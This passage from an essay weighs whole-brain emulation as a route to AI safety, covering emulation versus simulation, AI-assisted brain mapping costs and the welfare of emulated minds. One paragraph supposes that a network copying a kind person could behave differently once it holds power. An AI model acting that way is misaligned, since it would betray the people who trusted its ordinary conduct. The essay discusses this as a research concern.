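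Seven years might be soon enough to matter, but the method gives up much of what made emulation attractive. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only produces the same outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary doesn't mention, whereas an emulation would remember it or report that it couldn't.

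The same problem affects whether these networks can be trusted. A network that copies how a kind person behaves in ordinary life may behave differently when it has power that the person never had. The 2024 participants recognised that such networks might fail in unfamiliar situations. This is the alignment problem again, and developers already have language models that have learned a great deal about human values from text. Building networks that copy people could help neuroscientists run experiments, but there is little reason to trust one with making AI safe.

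### Let AI speed up the work

AI has already removed much of the most tedious work in brain mapping. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that the human checking needed to map one mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI system that Schons says cuts this work about 80-fold, which would reduce the cost to roughly $90–260 million. Tools like this do little besides trace neurons, so an agreement to delay advanced AI could exempt them.

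However, Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process as much, because laboratories still have to preserve, slice, stain and image real tissue. Suppose emulation would take 20 years, with half of that spent on work that AI can do ten times faster. The total would fall only to 11 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below ten. Using AI to speed up this work is probably the most useful form of cooperation for emulation researchers, but it doesn't bring human emulation close enough to change the order in which the technologies arrive.

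### Might emulations suffer?

Even if emulation could arrive first, it might be wrong to create minds that can suffer. At the 2023 workshop, the philosopher Robert Long counted emulations among the easier cases for AI welfare, because they are so similar to humans.

If he is right, Salamon's suggestion to test copies of a person with bribes and keep them under surveillance looks cruel. The economist Robin Hanson told the same workshop that most emulations would work long hours for subsistence wages, though he expected them to live without hunger, disease or pain.

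Developing a faithful copy may be worse. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning could be confused or insane, and researchers might have to run many faulty emulations before one worked. The scan would kill the person, at least temporarily. A volunteer can consent to that in advance, but the copy may feel differently once it is running.

Supporters can reply that AI might kill everyone, and that harm to a small number of volunteers would be justified to prevent this. The less likely emulation is to arrive in time, the weaker this reply is. Meanwhile, researchers could agree on standards for the treatment of emulated animals. These standards wouldn't help anyone build AI, and they would still be useful if emulation came after AI.

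The standards would have to account for disagreement about which systems can feel anything. Andregg believes that Eon's fly is conscious in a limited way, while Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious.
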